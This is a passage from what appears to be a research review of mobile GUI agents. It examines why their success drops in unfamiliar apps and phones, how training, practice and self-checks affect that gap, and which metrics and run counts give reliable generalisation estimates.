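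In the categories where plans helped, they helped more in the original apps than in the new ones, and the gap between the two grew from 14.9 to 18.8 points. The change in the gap is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point reduction to a 13-point increase), but it doesn't support the idea that agents fail in new apps mainly because they don't know the general steps. If that were the main reason, a plan should have helped most in the new apps. Tran and colleagues conclude that a plan helps an agent carry out a task it can already relate to the app's interface, but doesn't supply what is missing in an unfamiliar one.

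That conclusion is plausible for small models, but the experiment left out the stronger commercial agents and tested only one kind of planning help, a list of steps written without seeing the app. Such a list may omit a step the app requires or include one it doesn't. Small models may also follow the list too rigidly or handle the longer prompt badly, which would help explain why so many successes became failures.

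In the main results, better control-finding also did not consistently narrow the gap. Adding the specialist grounder to Gemini cut its gap on the inherited templates from 29 points to 13, but widened it on the new templates from 20 points to 27. GPT-5.1's gap also narrowed on the inherited templates and widened on the new ones, by about three points. If poor grounding were the only cause of the gap, the grounder should have narrowed it on both sets of templates.

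### Would directions for the particular app help more?

To turn a general plan into the right taps, an agent needs to know the specific app, such as which menu contains the privacy settings. Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues tested whether agents do better with this knowledge in *Not All Graphs Are Maps* (2026). Their software explores an app in advance and records how to reach each screen it finds. When a user makes a request, the software retrieves the most suitable screen and adds directions for reaching it to the agent's prompt.

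The test measures only whether the agent finds the right screen. An agent told to set an alarm, for example, succeeds when it reaches the page for creating one, before it has to choose the time. On 84 tasks in six apps, directions raised the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 52.4% to 58.3% and that of Qwen-VL-Max from 59.5% to 71.4%. Neither increase is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.38 and p ≈ 0.08, respectively).

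In 22 of the 48 failures that Orsini and colleagues classified, the directions were at fault because the software had retrieved the wrong screen. UI-TARS's success rate rose to 70.2% with records from manual exploration, an increase too large to put down to chance. Good directions can therefore help at least one agent navigate, although Qwen-VL-Max did slightly worse with the manual records than with the automatic ones.

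Directions gave little or no benefit in the calendar app, where agents often reached the right page and then failed to set the date or time. Knowing how to reach a page doesn't help an agent operate an awkward control on it. The study also has no comparison between familiar and unfamiliar apps, so it can't show whether directions would narrow the gap in AnyAppBench. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) investigates another approach, which is to let an agent keep adapting after it encounters a new app.

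### Why the causes of failure remain uncertain

Tran and colleagues also tried to classify the failures directly. A person reviewed 559 failed attempts and gave each one a label:

| Label | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Sensible plan, wrong control or screen | 194 |
| Planning | Wrong or missing step, or stopping too early | 151 |
| Execution | Invalid command, timeout or similar fault in the agent's software | 86 |
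| Environment or detector | Apparent fault in the app, the phone or the success detector | 62 |
| Mixed | Planning and grounding both to blame | 51 |
| Unknown | Not enough evidence | 15 |

In the category covering messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks, planning accounted for 45% of the labelled failures, compared with 15% in the other five categories. Some of that difference may reflect the labellers, because different people labelled different categories. Only one person labelled each attempt, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

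Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B, labelled many more failures. Gemini chose the same label as the person 45% of the time, and Qwen 36%. Some matches would happen by chance, so Tran and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.13 for Qwen.

The two models agreed with each other even less, giving the same label to 26% of 4,525 failures (kappa 0.06). Gemini attributed most failures to planning, while Qwen attributed them mainly to grounding and execution. A reader's view of what agents need to improve would therefore depend on which model's labels they saw.

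Both models classified a larger share of failures as interface problems in the new apps than in the original ones. Gemini classified 18% as execution faults, up from 11%, and Qwen classified 47% as grounding problems, up from 42%. This fits the weak effect of general plans, but the increases are small compared with the disagreement between the models.

The 62 failures with an apparent fault in the app, the phone or the detector make up 11% of the labelled sample, and in some of them the agent may have done nothing wrong. Tran and colleagues treat these labels as suspicions because they did not separately audit the detectors. If such faults are more common in the 41 new apps than in the 11 that AndroidWorld's developers had already prepared for testing, the measured gap is somewhat larger than the real one.

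## Does training on varied environments close the gap?

In experiments, training agents on a wider range of phones and apps has raised their success rates in environments they had never seen. It has done less to close the generalisation gap, because it often raises success rates in familiar environments by as much or more.

### Seven training phones or thirty-five

Lee and colleagues recorded themselves completing six tasks once on each of B-MoCA's 35 training phones, making 210 demonstrations. They used these to train two kinds of agent by behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to choose the action the person took on each screen. One was the smaller, eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which read the screen description. The other worked from a screenshot shrunk to 128 by 256 pixels and picked one of 385 actions: a tap on one of 378 fixed points, a swipe in one of four directions,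 or a press of one of three navigation buttons.

The screenshot agent succeeded at least 40% of the time on each of the six tasks in the test environments, including the ten-digit phone call that GPT-4o never completed zero-shot. But it did much better on phones it had trained on. It opened the "add a language" page in the phone's settings more than 90% of the time on the training phones and 53% of the time on the test phones.

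When the agent was trained on only seven phones, its success rate on the test phones was 23%. If that agent also mastered its training phones, adding 28 more cut the gap between training and test performance from roughly 70 percentage points to roughly 40. Lee and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that domain randomisation, the robotics technique of training in deliberately varied surroundings, also works for phones.

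However, the agent trained on more phones also had more demonstrations, 210 compared with 42, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. A fairer test would give both agents 210 demonstrations, with one set recorded on 35 phones and the other recorded on seven phones, five times each. Variety probably mattered, since five recordings of the same task on the same phone would contain nearly the same taps, but the experiment can't show how much.

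In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach an agent to call 911 on just one phone, with a larger reward for each further step it got right. After 3,500 attempts it had learned the task on that phone, but it failed on a slightly different one. Agents that practised on ten phones improved on the test phones, though their task was only to open Gmail.

*AppBuddy* (2021) describes an earlier failure of the same kind. An agent that had learned to set an alarm in one clock app couldn't do it in a similar one, probably because it had memorised which numbered element to choose on each screen. It succeeded in the second app only after the researchers shuffled its description of the screen during training. Shuffling made the memorised numbers useless, so the agent had to learn from each element's text. Varying the phones should work similarly, by making it useless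 to memorise button positions.

### What the training phones left out

Variety in training can only help with the features that vary. All 35 training phones were Pixel 3s, and the fine-tuned Llama 3 failed on the tablet. It also failed on phones set to Korean. Most of the training phones were set to US English, and any other locale could have appeared on at most four phones and in at most 24 demonstrations.

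Fine-tuning still helped. The trained model did better on all six tasks than the much larger Llama 3 70B without fine-tuning. It could also set both simple and repeating alarms on test phones that closely resembled the training ones. On most test phones, though, it failed to open the language page or change the Wikipedia feed.

Poor generalisation explains only part of this, because the model also had limited success on the live training phones, where it couldn't recover from its own mistakes. Training on more phones might not have fixed that, because the demonstrations contain few examples of how to get back from a wrong screen. The people who recorded them were trying to do each task as efficiently as possible.

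### New details, new tasks and new apps

Reinforcement learning avoids that limitation, because the agent practises on a live phone and can learn from its own mistakes. Gu and colleagues used it to test how far practice carries over to increasingly unfamiliar tasks. They used the same emulated phone throughout, so their results concern variety in tasks and apps, not in screen size or layout.

They started with UI-TARS-7B, an open model that had already learned from recorded demonstrations, and trained it with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task eight times. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

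advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same credit, including any wrong taps in a successful attempt. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, training has no difference to learn from.

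Gu and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of three levels of novelty, each for 500 rounds of 16 attempts:

| What is new in the test | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 1,149 instances of 78 templates in 17 apps | 234 instances of the same templates | 21.8 |
| Template | 836 instances of 57 templates in 14 apps | 54 instances of 18 other templates in the same apps | 15.7 |
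| App | 905 instances of 62 templates in 12 apps | 48 instances of 16 templates in five other apps | 8.3 |

The better-known gain of 26.1 points for new details comes from a longer run of 2,000 rounds, which began with easy tasks and ended with a test on all 116 AndroidWorld templates. The 21.8 in the table is fairer to compare with the other two figures.

The gains on new templates and new apps levelled off early while success on the training tasks kept rising, so further training widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A second training algorithm, PPO, gave gains of 17.1, 15.7 and 8.3 points, so the pattern doesn't seem to be specific to GRPO.

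The result for new apps rests on very few tasks. A gain of 8.3 percentage points on 48 test instances is four extra successes, from 9 to 13. Half of the instances come from one recipe app, while the clock and the audio recorder supply three each. A different choice of five apps could easily have produced a noticeably larger or smaller gain.

Some of the agent's new abilities show why practice carries over better to new templates than to new apps. During training, it learned to use the recipe app's search function to find and delete recipes with a certain ingredient. It could then delete recipes by name, which it had not practised, because the same search function worked for both tasks. In an app it has never used, it would first have to find out whether there is a search function and where it is. This fits Tran and colleagues' finding that agents' performance fell about as much in new apps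 on AndroidWorld's own templates as on newly written ones, even though several of the agents had been tuned on AndroidWorld's templates.

*AndroidWorld* has only 20 apps, and Gu and colleagues suggest that a larger pool would offer more skills that carry over. But each new task needs a reliable way to reward success. When they replaced AndroidWorld's success detectors with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, on easy tasks only, the gain after 400 rounds fell from 26.2 points to 11.5. Gemini often rewarded failed attempts, and did so more as training went on.

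A language model can still be a useful judge. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) used one to reward an agent for individual steps as well as finished tasks while it practised in live iPhone apps. On Android, which the training did not include, the agent did nearly seven times as well as a version trained only on demonstrations. This is strong evidence that practice on one system can help on another. But it doesn't measure the gap between the systems, because it compares two agents on Android rather than one agent on both systems. An improvement that large is also easiest to achieve from a low starting point.

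### Practising in the new app

An agent that gains little from practice in other apps could instead practise in the new app itself. Gu and colleagues gave their agent eight practice instances in each of the five unseen apps and 50 more rounds of training. Training a separate copy for each app raised the success rate by 10.4 points, or five more successes out of 48. That was 6.3 points better than training one copy on all five apps.

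The practice tasks used the same templates as the test, with different details, so the agent was already familiar with both the app and the types of task when it was tested. The result is a useful measure of how quickly the agent can learn an app, but it no longer shows how well the agent copes with one it has never seen.

*CoAdapt-GUI* adds written notes to this kind of practice. As the agent tries tasks in a new app, a second model compares the successful and failed attempts and proposes changes to the notes, which describe procedures, common mistakes and ways to check that a task is complete. The system then tests different versions of the notes in further attempts and keeps the most successful one. The same attempts also train a small set of extra parameters attached to the agent's model. Both the notes and the parameters stay fixed during the final test.

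The researchers tested this method in two settings. The first repeated Gu and colleagues' test, with new details for practised tasks. The second used a different model, 13 new apps, and test templates that differed from the practice ones. Six of the apps were in the same Google Play categories as apps in the original training, and seven were in new categories.

| | New details for practised tasks | New tasks, familiar category | New tasks, new category |
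|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 27.1% | 47.2% | 29.4% |
| Notes from earlier apps, no practice | 28.8% | 56.5% | 29.4% |
| Practice changes the parameters only | 37.5% | 53.7% | 25.5% |
| Practice changes the notes only | 35.0% | 63.9% | 31.4% |
| Practice changes both | 45.0% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Changing both worked best in every column. In the second setting, it raised the overall success rate from 38.6% to 52.9%, but almost all of the improvement was in familiar app categories. The agent gained 23 points in those and five in new categories, or only two or three extra successes in 51 attempts. The gap between familiar and new categories doubled, from about 18 points to 36.

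The notes help to explain this. The agent could start with notes from similar apps in a familiar category, which raised its success rate by nine points before it had practised, but it had no notes to start with in a new category. The two groups also contain different tasks, so some of the difference may come from how hard the tasks were to learn.

Learning an app through practice also took an average of nine to ten hours on a high-end graphics processor in the second setting, where the agent could make up to 160 attempts in each app. The method also needs a phone that can be reset after each attempt and a way to tell the agent whether it succeeded. Few people would let an agent practise this way in a banking app with their real account.

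### From a simulated phone to a real one

A simulated app makes that kind of practice safe. An agent can transfer imitation money any number of times in MobileGym, the browser-based imitation of Android that Park and colleagues used to compare ten users. Wu and colleagues built it with 28 apps whose contents the software can read, change and restore. One server can run hundreds of copies.

MobileGym varies the wording of the instruction, details such as names and amounts, and the data stored in the apps. The software could also change system settings and device properties, but the tasks do not systematically vary the layout, the text size or the type of phone. Training in MobileGym therefore exposes an agent to many users' data, but not to the range of phones in B-MoCA.

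Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, for ten rounds of 96 attempts. Its success rate on 256 simulated test tasks rose from 9.4% to 22.2%. They then tested the model on a real Redmi phone, before and after training:

| 59 selected tasks | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated phone | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 |
| Real phone | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 |

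About 95% of the gain carried over to the real phone. In one attempt on that phone, the trained model worked out that its Reddit post needed a label before it could be published, while the untrained model kept tapping the disabled "Post" button.

The choice of tasks makes the gain look larger than it would be across the whole test. Wu and colleagues left out eight tasks that they could not run safely or fairly on the real phone, and 189 that the model had failed at least three times out of four in simulation both before and after training. When they tried 15 of the 189 on the real phone, both versions of the model failed all 15. The selection doesn't undermine the finding that the gain carried over to the real phone, because the attempts there were new, but 40 points is not a realistic estimate of the improvement on everyday tasks.

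The experiment also provides little evidence about whether training closes the gap, because the gap was small to begin with. The model did almost as well on the real phone as in simulation both before training (a difference of 1.7 points) and after it (3.8 points). The real-device test used a single phone and the same apps that MobileGym imitates. Wu and colleagues fairly describe the result as an "existence proof" that such training can work on a real device. Whether it would work as well on a tablet or with large text remains untested.

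*OpenMobile-2* (2026) takes the approach further, with 512 training tasks in an environment called MobileGym++. Each task has its own fixed starting state, and the researchers monitored progress on MobileGym's 256 test tasks. Training on more tasks may well make an agent more capable, but testing it in the simulator can't show how well it would work on a different phone.

### Recovering from mistakes without more training

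Agents can also improve without any training. After studying how agents failed in AndroidReality, Liu and colleagues added a self-check before every action. The agent's own model looks at the latest screenshot and recent actions and answers four questions:

- Is the agent repeating an action that doesn't work?
- Did the last action have the intended effect?
- Is something unrelated, such as a pop-up, in the way?
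- Does the current screen still belong to the task?

If the answers reveal a problem, the model receives a special prompt for the next few actions. The instruction for a repeated tap is to try another control or route. For a pop-up, it is to close the window and not follow its instructions. The agent then returns to its task.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on GUI-Owl-7B. With AndroidReality's alterations, the number of failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 out of 116. Without them, it fell from 44 to 35. As success rates, the results are:

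| | Unaltered phone | Altered phone | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without self-checks | 62.1% | 48.3% | 13.8 |
| With self-checks | 69.8% | 56.9% | 12.9 |

The agent became better at both versions of the test, but the gap barely changed. The arithmetic is simple:

new gap = old gap + gain on the unaltered phone − gain on the altered phone

Counted in tasks, that is 16 + 9 − 10 = 15. If the two gains are equal, the gap stays the same, however large they are. An agent that improved from 60% to 80% on a standard phone and from 40% to 60% on an altered one would be much more useful, but its gap would still be 20 points.

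Even the one-task reduction may be due to chance. In the main AndroidReality results, the same agent failed 42 tasks on the unaltered phone instead of 44. With that figure, the self-checks would have reduced the gap from 18 tasks to 15. Neither reduction is large enough to show that the method helps more on altered phones, and the test covered only one agent, GUI-Owl-7B.

The similar gains make sense, because agents also repeat useless taps and stop too early on ordinary phones. The alterations only made these weaknesses easier to notice. To narrow the gap, a method would have to prevent failures that the alterations cause, such as tapping where a button used to be. The screenshot agent in B-MoCA may have learned to do something like this from its 28 extra phones, but the study can't separate the effect of those phones from that of the extra demonstrations.

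## Which number best describes how well an agent generalises?

When Liu and colleagues added self-checks to GUI-Owl-7B, the gap between its success rates on the ordinary and altered phones hardly changed. But its rate on the altered phone rose from 78% to 81% of its rate on the ordinary phone. Adding the same number of points to both rates always makes the lower one a larger fraction of the higher one. Whether the method seems to improve generalisation therefore depends partly on whether researchers report the gap or the ratio.

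### Five summaries of the same results

In *VenusBench-Mobile*, for example, Gemini 3 Pro worked with UI-Venus-72B on 20 tasks, and its success rates in the five settings were 35%, 35%, 25%, 35% and 30%.

| Summary | Formula | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | Sum of the success rates ÷ number of environments | 32% |
| Gap | Reference rate − average rate in the changed environments | 3.75 points |
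| Share retained | Average rate in the changed environments ÷ reference rate | 89% |
| Spread | √(average of (rate − mean success)²) | 4 points |
| All-variants rate | Tasks passed in every environment ÷ all tasks | 15% |

The first four summaries need only the success rate in each environment. The all-variants rate, which *VenusBench-Mobile* calls the Stability Pass Rate, also depends on which tasks the agent passed:

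all-variants rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) ÷ M

M is the number of tasks, and each p is 1 if the agent passes every version of that task and 0 otherwise. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines "worst-case success" as each task's lowest outcome across all the changes, averaged over all tasks. When every outcome is 1 or 0, this is the same as the all-variants rate. Worst-case success differs from the success rate in the agent's worst environment, which is 25% for Gemini.

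Researchers also define the share retained in slightly different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) caps it at 100%, so an agent that does better after a change counts as unaffected. When results are noisy, the cap can lower the average even if the change makes no real difference, because some agents will do worse by chance and equally lucky results can't offset them.

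### How the choice changes the ranking

The results that Tran and colleagues report for agents in new apps show how far these measures can disagree. These are three of their 13 agents, on the task templates inherited from AndroidWorld:

| Agent | Original apps | New apps | Gap in points | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 29.0 | 64% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 31.6% | 19.5% | 12.1 | 62% |
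| UI-Venus-7B | 25.1% | 22.5% | 2.6 | 90% |

UI-Venus-7B had the smallest gap of all 13 agents and kept the largest share of its original success rate, but Gemini succeeded more than twice as often in the new apps. GUI-Owl-7B lost less than half as many points as Gemini but kept a slightly smaller share of its original success rate.

Tran and colleagues write that the models that do well in the original apps lose the most. This is broadly true when the loss is measured in percentage points, but much less so when it is measured as a share of the original success rate. UI-Voyager-4B kept the smallest share, 53%, though it started 27 points below Gemini. On the newly written templates, Gemini kept 75% of its success rate and UI-Venus-7B kept 67%, so measuring by share instead of points reverses which of the two lost more.

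The share retained also becomes less informative when success rates are very high. An agent that falls from 98% to 94% keeps 96% of its success rate but fails three times as often. Gemini's failure rate on the inherited templates rose from 19% to 48%, about two and a half times, while UI-Venus-7B's barely changed because it was already failing three-quarters of the time. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on customer-service and general-assistant tasks and found that most were close to the maximum share retained when the format of their tools and data changed, so the measure does little to distinguish those models. They note that they tested only some of the changes an agent might meet.

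### Why weak agents can look stable

An agent that starts at 10% can lose at most ten points, however badly it copes with a new phone. This is a floor effect, and it can make a weak agent look like the best at generalising. The same five summaries for four of the agents in *VenusBench-Mobile* are:

| Agent | Mean success | Gap in points | Share retained | Spread in points | All-variants rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
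| Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 32% | 3.75 | 89% | 4.0 | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B | 28% | 15 | 63% | 9.3 | 5% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 24% | 1.25 | 95% | 5.8 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 10% | 0 | 100% | 3.2 | 0% |

Qwen3-VL-30B comes first on three of the five measures, although it failed 90% of its attempts. It completed two tasks in the original setting, three with reworded instructions and one on the tablet. The gain and the loss cancel out, so its average gap is zero.

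Dividing by the reference rate removes the limit on how large a weak agent's drop can appear, but it makes the result very sensitive to single tasks. Gemini and Qwen3-VL-30B each completed one fewer task on the tablet than in the original setting, yet Gemini kept 86% of its success rate (six tasks instead of seven) and Qwen3-VL-30B kept 50% (one instead of two).

One remedy is to leave out the tasks that an agent never completes, as *OpenApps* does for its best-known averages, but then each agent has its own set of tasks. Another is to keep only the tasks that the agent completed in the reference environment and count how many it completes elsewhere. This exaggerates the loss, because some of those successes were lucky. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing each task on any phone. If we keep only the tasks it completed on the first phone, its reference rate is 100%. On a second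 phone, it will complete about half of them. It seems to have lost half its ability, even though changing the phone made no difference. Choosing the tasks from one set of runs and measuring the reference rate in another avoids this problem.

### Comparing variation within and across app versions

An agent's results also vary when nothing about the app changes. *OpenApps* therefore compares two standard deviations, one for repeated attempts in a single version of the apps and one for attempts in all the versions together:

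ratio = deviation within one version ÷ deviation across all versions

If the version makes no difference, the ratio should be close to 1. For Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, it was below one half. To see what that means, it helps to square the deviations, because variances add up. With equal numbers of attempts in each version:

overall variance = average variance within versions + variance of the versions' success rates

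When the overall standard deviation is twice the standard deviation within a version, a quarter of the variance comes from within versions and three-quarters from differences between them. This is only a rough reading of the results in *OpenApps*, because standard deviations calculated from a few attempts tend to be too low, which exaggerates the share that comes from differences between versions.

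The ratio doesn't show whether a change improved or reduced an agent's success rate. Misleading text raised Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 15 points, which adds to its variation just as a 15-point loss would. A developer who saw only the ratio might look for a weakness that the agent doesn't have.

Floor effects also appear in these deviations. For a task that an agent completes with probability p, the standard deviation of its results is √(p × (1 − p)), which is zero when the agent always fails. In the standard version of the apps, LLaVA-1.6 succeeded 2% of the time and had the lowest average deviation of six agents, 0.03, while Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 75% of the time and had the highest, 0.27.

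*OpenApps* also reports the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the results from their mean, and reaches similar conclusions. This is weak support for the first analysis, because both measures depend only on the success rate when every result is a success or a failure. For a success rate p, the mean absolute deviation is then 2 × p × (1 − p).

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure of consistency with the same property. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed, and then average over the tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. They designed their measures to be separate from ability, so a perfect consistency score means little without the success rate.

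### What it takes to pass every variant

*VenusBench-Mobile* treats its low all-variants rates as evidence of "extreme brittleness". Six of the nine agents scored 0%, and the best, Gemini, scored 15%. However, the agents' success rates in the separate settings limit how high these scores could be.

An agent's all-variants rate cannot exceed its success rate in its worst setting, because any task it passes in every setting is also one it passes in that setting. Gemini did worst with the reworded instructions, where it completed five of the 20 tasks (25%). It passed three tasks (15%) in all five settings.

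For comparison, suppose that every task were equally hard and that success in one setting had no connection with success in another. The chance of passing a task in all five settings would then be:

0.35 × 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.30 ≈ 0.003

That is about 0.3%, or most likely none of the 20 tasks. Gemini's 15% is far closer to the highest possible figure than to 0.3%, so it tended to succeed at the same tasks each time. Much of that overlap probably comes from some tasks being easier than others.

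The limit was even tighter for the weaker agents. GUI-Owl-7B completed nothing on the tablet, so its all-variants rate had to be zero. UI-Venus-72B and Qwen3-VL-30B each completed one task in their worst setting, so they could have scored at most 5%. UI-Venus-7B had the same limit and scored 5%. MAI-UI-8B's zero is better evidence of instability, because it completed at least three tasks in every setting but no single task in all five. For most of the other weaker agents, a rate near zero reflects low ability at least as much as sensitivity to the setting.

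Random failures also lower the all-variants rate. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of eight of the 20 tasks and no chance of completing the other 12, whatever the setting. Its mean success rate is 32%, the same as Gemini's. Its chance of completing one of the eight tasks five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so its expected all-variants rate is 13%. That is close to Gemini's 15%, even though the settings have no effect on this agent.

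Repeating the tasks in one unchanged environment separates luck from the effect of the settings. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for agents that operate desktop computers: All-Pass@4, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all four independent runs. If an agent passed 13% of tasks in all five runs on the same phone and 13% in all five different settings, there would be no sign that the settings made it less reliable.

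The all-variants rate also depends on the number of variants. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success in each variant would pass a task in all of them 59% of the time with five variants and 35% of the time with ten. The rates in *VenusBench-Mobile*, which has five settings, are therefore not comparable with those of Park and colleagues, who count the tasks that an agent completes for all ten users.

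Despite its faults, the all-variants rate can show whether a higher mean comes with greater consistency. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on demonstrations from eight fictional users and tested it on ten others. Its mean success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it completed for all ten users fell from 22.5% to 20%. Completing a task for seven users instead of three raises the mean but leaves the all-variants rate unchanged. The fall amounts to three tasks out of 120, so it may be chance, but the training clearly did not produce the improvement in consistency that the higher mean might suggest.

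Park and colleagues then trained the agent further with reinforcement learning. They compared its attempts at the same kind of task for two different users and rewarded success on the steps where the screen showed personal content. This raised the mean to 64.5% and the all-users rate to 27.5%, so the result no longer depended on which measure they used.

### Which number suits which purpose

A developer deciding which agent to release needs its success rate in each environment, because an agent with a good average can still fail on one type of phone. To combine the rates, the developer should weight each environment by how many customers use it. With equal weights, Gemini's mean success in *VenusBench-Mobile* is 32% and GPT-5.1's is 28%. But if 90% of customers used the original setting and 10% used the tablet, GPT-5.1 would average 38% and Gemini 34.5%. The gap in each environment is more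 useful than any average for finding faults, because it shows which set-up needs work.

A user mostly needs to know the success rate on a phone like their own. Someone who always uses the same phone gains little from knowing that an agent also works on nine others. Consistency matters more when the user doesn't check the result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that completes 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it works unsupervised. For unsupervised work, the most relevant figure is the share of tasks the agent completes every time, across repeated attempts and the changes the user's phone goes through, such as switching to a dark theme.

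A researcher comparing methods should report the success rates in both the reference and the changed environments, so that readers can calculate the gap and the share retained. The clearest comparisons are between agents with similar reference rates. On the inherited templates in Tran and colleagues' test, UI-Venus-Navi-72B and GUI-Owl-7B were only two points apart in the original apps. UI-Venus-Navi-72B did better in the new apps, had the smaller gap and kept the larger share. If two agents have the same reference rate, these three measures must rank them in the same order. Researchers who train their own agents can often arrange this by saving versions at different points in training and comparing ones with equal reference rates.

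## What can three runs show?

Lee and colleagues report that GPT-4o has a success rate of 55.73 ± 0.95% on their standard phone, environment 100. This is an average over three runs, each a complete pass through the 131 tasks on that phone. The 0.95 is the standard error, an estimate of how far the average is likely to lie from the value that endless repetition would produce. The success rate falls to 48.85% in environment 101, where the icons are in different places, and this drop is large compared with the standard error. But the standard error reflects only the differences between runs. It would be just as small if the tasks were unrepresentative, or if environment 101 happened to be an unusually awkward phone.

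### Runs, tasks and environments

Suppose a tester gives an agent T tasks in each of E environments and repeats everything R times. The average success rate can be misleading for four reasons. The chosen environments may be easier or harder than most, and so may the chosen tasks. Some tasks may be unusually hard in particular environments, such as opening Wikipedia when its icon is missing. And the agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next at the same task in the same environment.

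If the phones and tasks are random samples, each of these adds a term to the variance of the average, which is the square of its standard error:

variance = V(environment) ÷ E + V(task) ÷ T + V(pairing) ÷ (E × T) + V(run) ÷ (E × T × R)

R appears only in the last term, so more runs shrink that term but not the other three. The table shows this for an agent that succeeds half the time. The variances in the first column are invented, but those for environments and runs are close to what GPT-4o's results in B-MoCA suggest. The other columns show how much of each variance remains after averaging over 131 tasks.

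| Source | Variance | One phone, three runs | One phone, ten runs | Ten phones, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 36 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 3.6 |
| Task | 1,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Pairing of task and environment | 364 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Run | 500 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2,500 | 52.3 | 51.4 | 16.5 |
| Standard error in points | | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.1 |

Going from three runs to ten on the same phone makes almost no difference to the standard error, but spreading the same 1,310 attempts across ten phones nearly halves it.

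Which terms matter depends on what the tester wants to know. A developer who cares only about these 131 tasks on this one phone needs just the last term, while someone who wants to know how the agent would do on people's phones in general needs all four.

### How precise is GPT-4o's score?

With hundreds of runs, a 95% interval would extend about two standard errors on either side of the average. Three runs give a much rougher estimate of the spread, so the interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors each way. For GPT-4o's average of 55.73%, that is about ±4.1 points, compared with ±1.9 if we used two standard errors.

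The interval should probably be slightly wider still, because Lee and colleagues seem to have divided the sum of squared deviations by three, the number of runs. The usual formula for a small sample divides by two. Each model completed a whole number of tasks in each run, so only certain standard errors are possible, and all nine reported for the three models and three phones fit whole numbers only if the divisor was three. The usual formula gives GPT-4o a standard error of 1.17 points and an interval of about ±5.0. With the same spread, ten runs would have narrowed the interval to about ±1.4.

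By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o completed between 70 and 76 tasks in each run in environment 100, and between 61 and 67 in environment 101. Its worst run on the first phone therefore beat its best run on the second. The average fell by nine tasks, from 73 to 64, or 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 11 points. Random differences between runs are a poor explanation for a fall that size, so three runs were enough to show that GPT-4o does worse on this particular phone.

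Three runs were not enough to estimate how much moving icons lowers performance on average, because each condition is a single phone. Environment 101 has one arrangement of icons, which hides Wikipedia, an app that 16 tasks use. Hiding Gmail instead could have directly affected only one task. To estimate the average, a tester would need several phones with different random arrangements, and would calculate the error bar from the spread between those phones.

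### Why identical runs give different results

GPT-4o's best and worst runs in environment 100 were five tasks apart, even though Lee and colleagues had set the model's temperature to 0, to remove randomness from its choices, and fixed its random seed. In principle, these settings should have made all three runs nearly identical.

A much larger study of coding agents found the same thing. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two agent programs, at temperature 0 and at a higher temperature. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on 500 software-repair tasks, making 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

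Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread between runs for any of the six pairings of model and program, and it increased the spread for four of them. It also changed how well the agents performed. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same program. A tester who uses temperature 0 to get a steadier score may get one that varies just as much, from an agent that behaves differently from the one people will use.

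The remaining randomness comes from the computers that run the model. They round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change which word is most probable. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). In the next sentence, it wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one attempt and "check" the source code in the other. In the first attempt, it looked in one file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

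Each step a phone-control agent takes also depends on its earlier steps, so a different first tap can lead to a different series of screens. Timing in an emulator can vary too, and a page may load before the agent next checks the screen in one run but after it in another.

Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the overall score does. In one of its programs, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run, but in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. Much of this variation averages out over 500 tasks, but less of it does over fewer. The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. If chance affected each attempt equally, it would be about 2.9 points on 131 tasks and 7.5 points on 20. GPT-4o's standard deviation in environment 100 was about 2.0 points.

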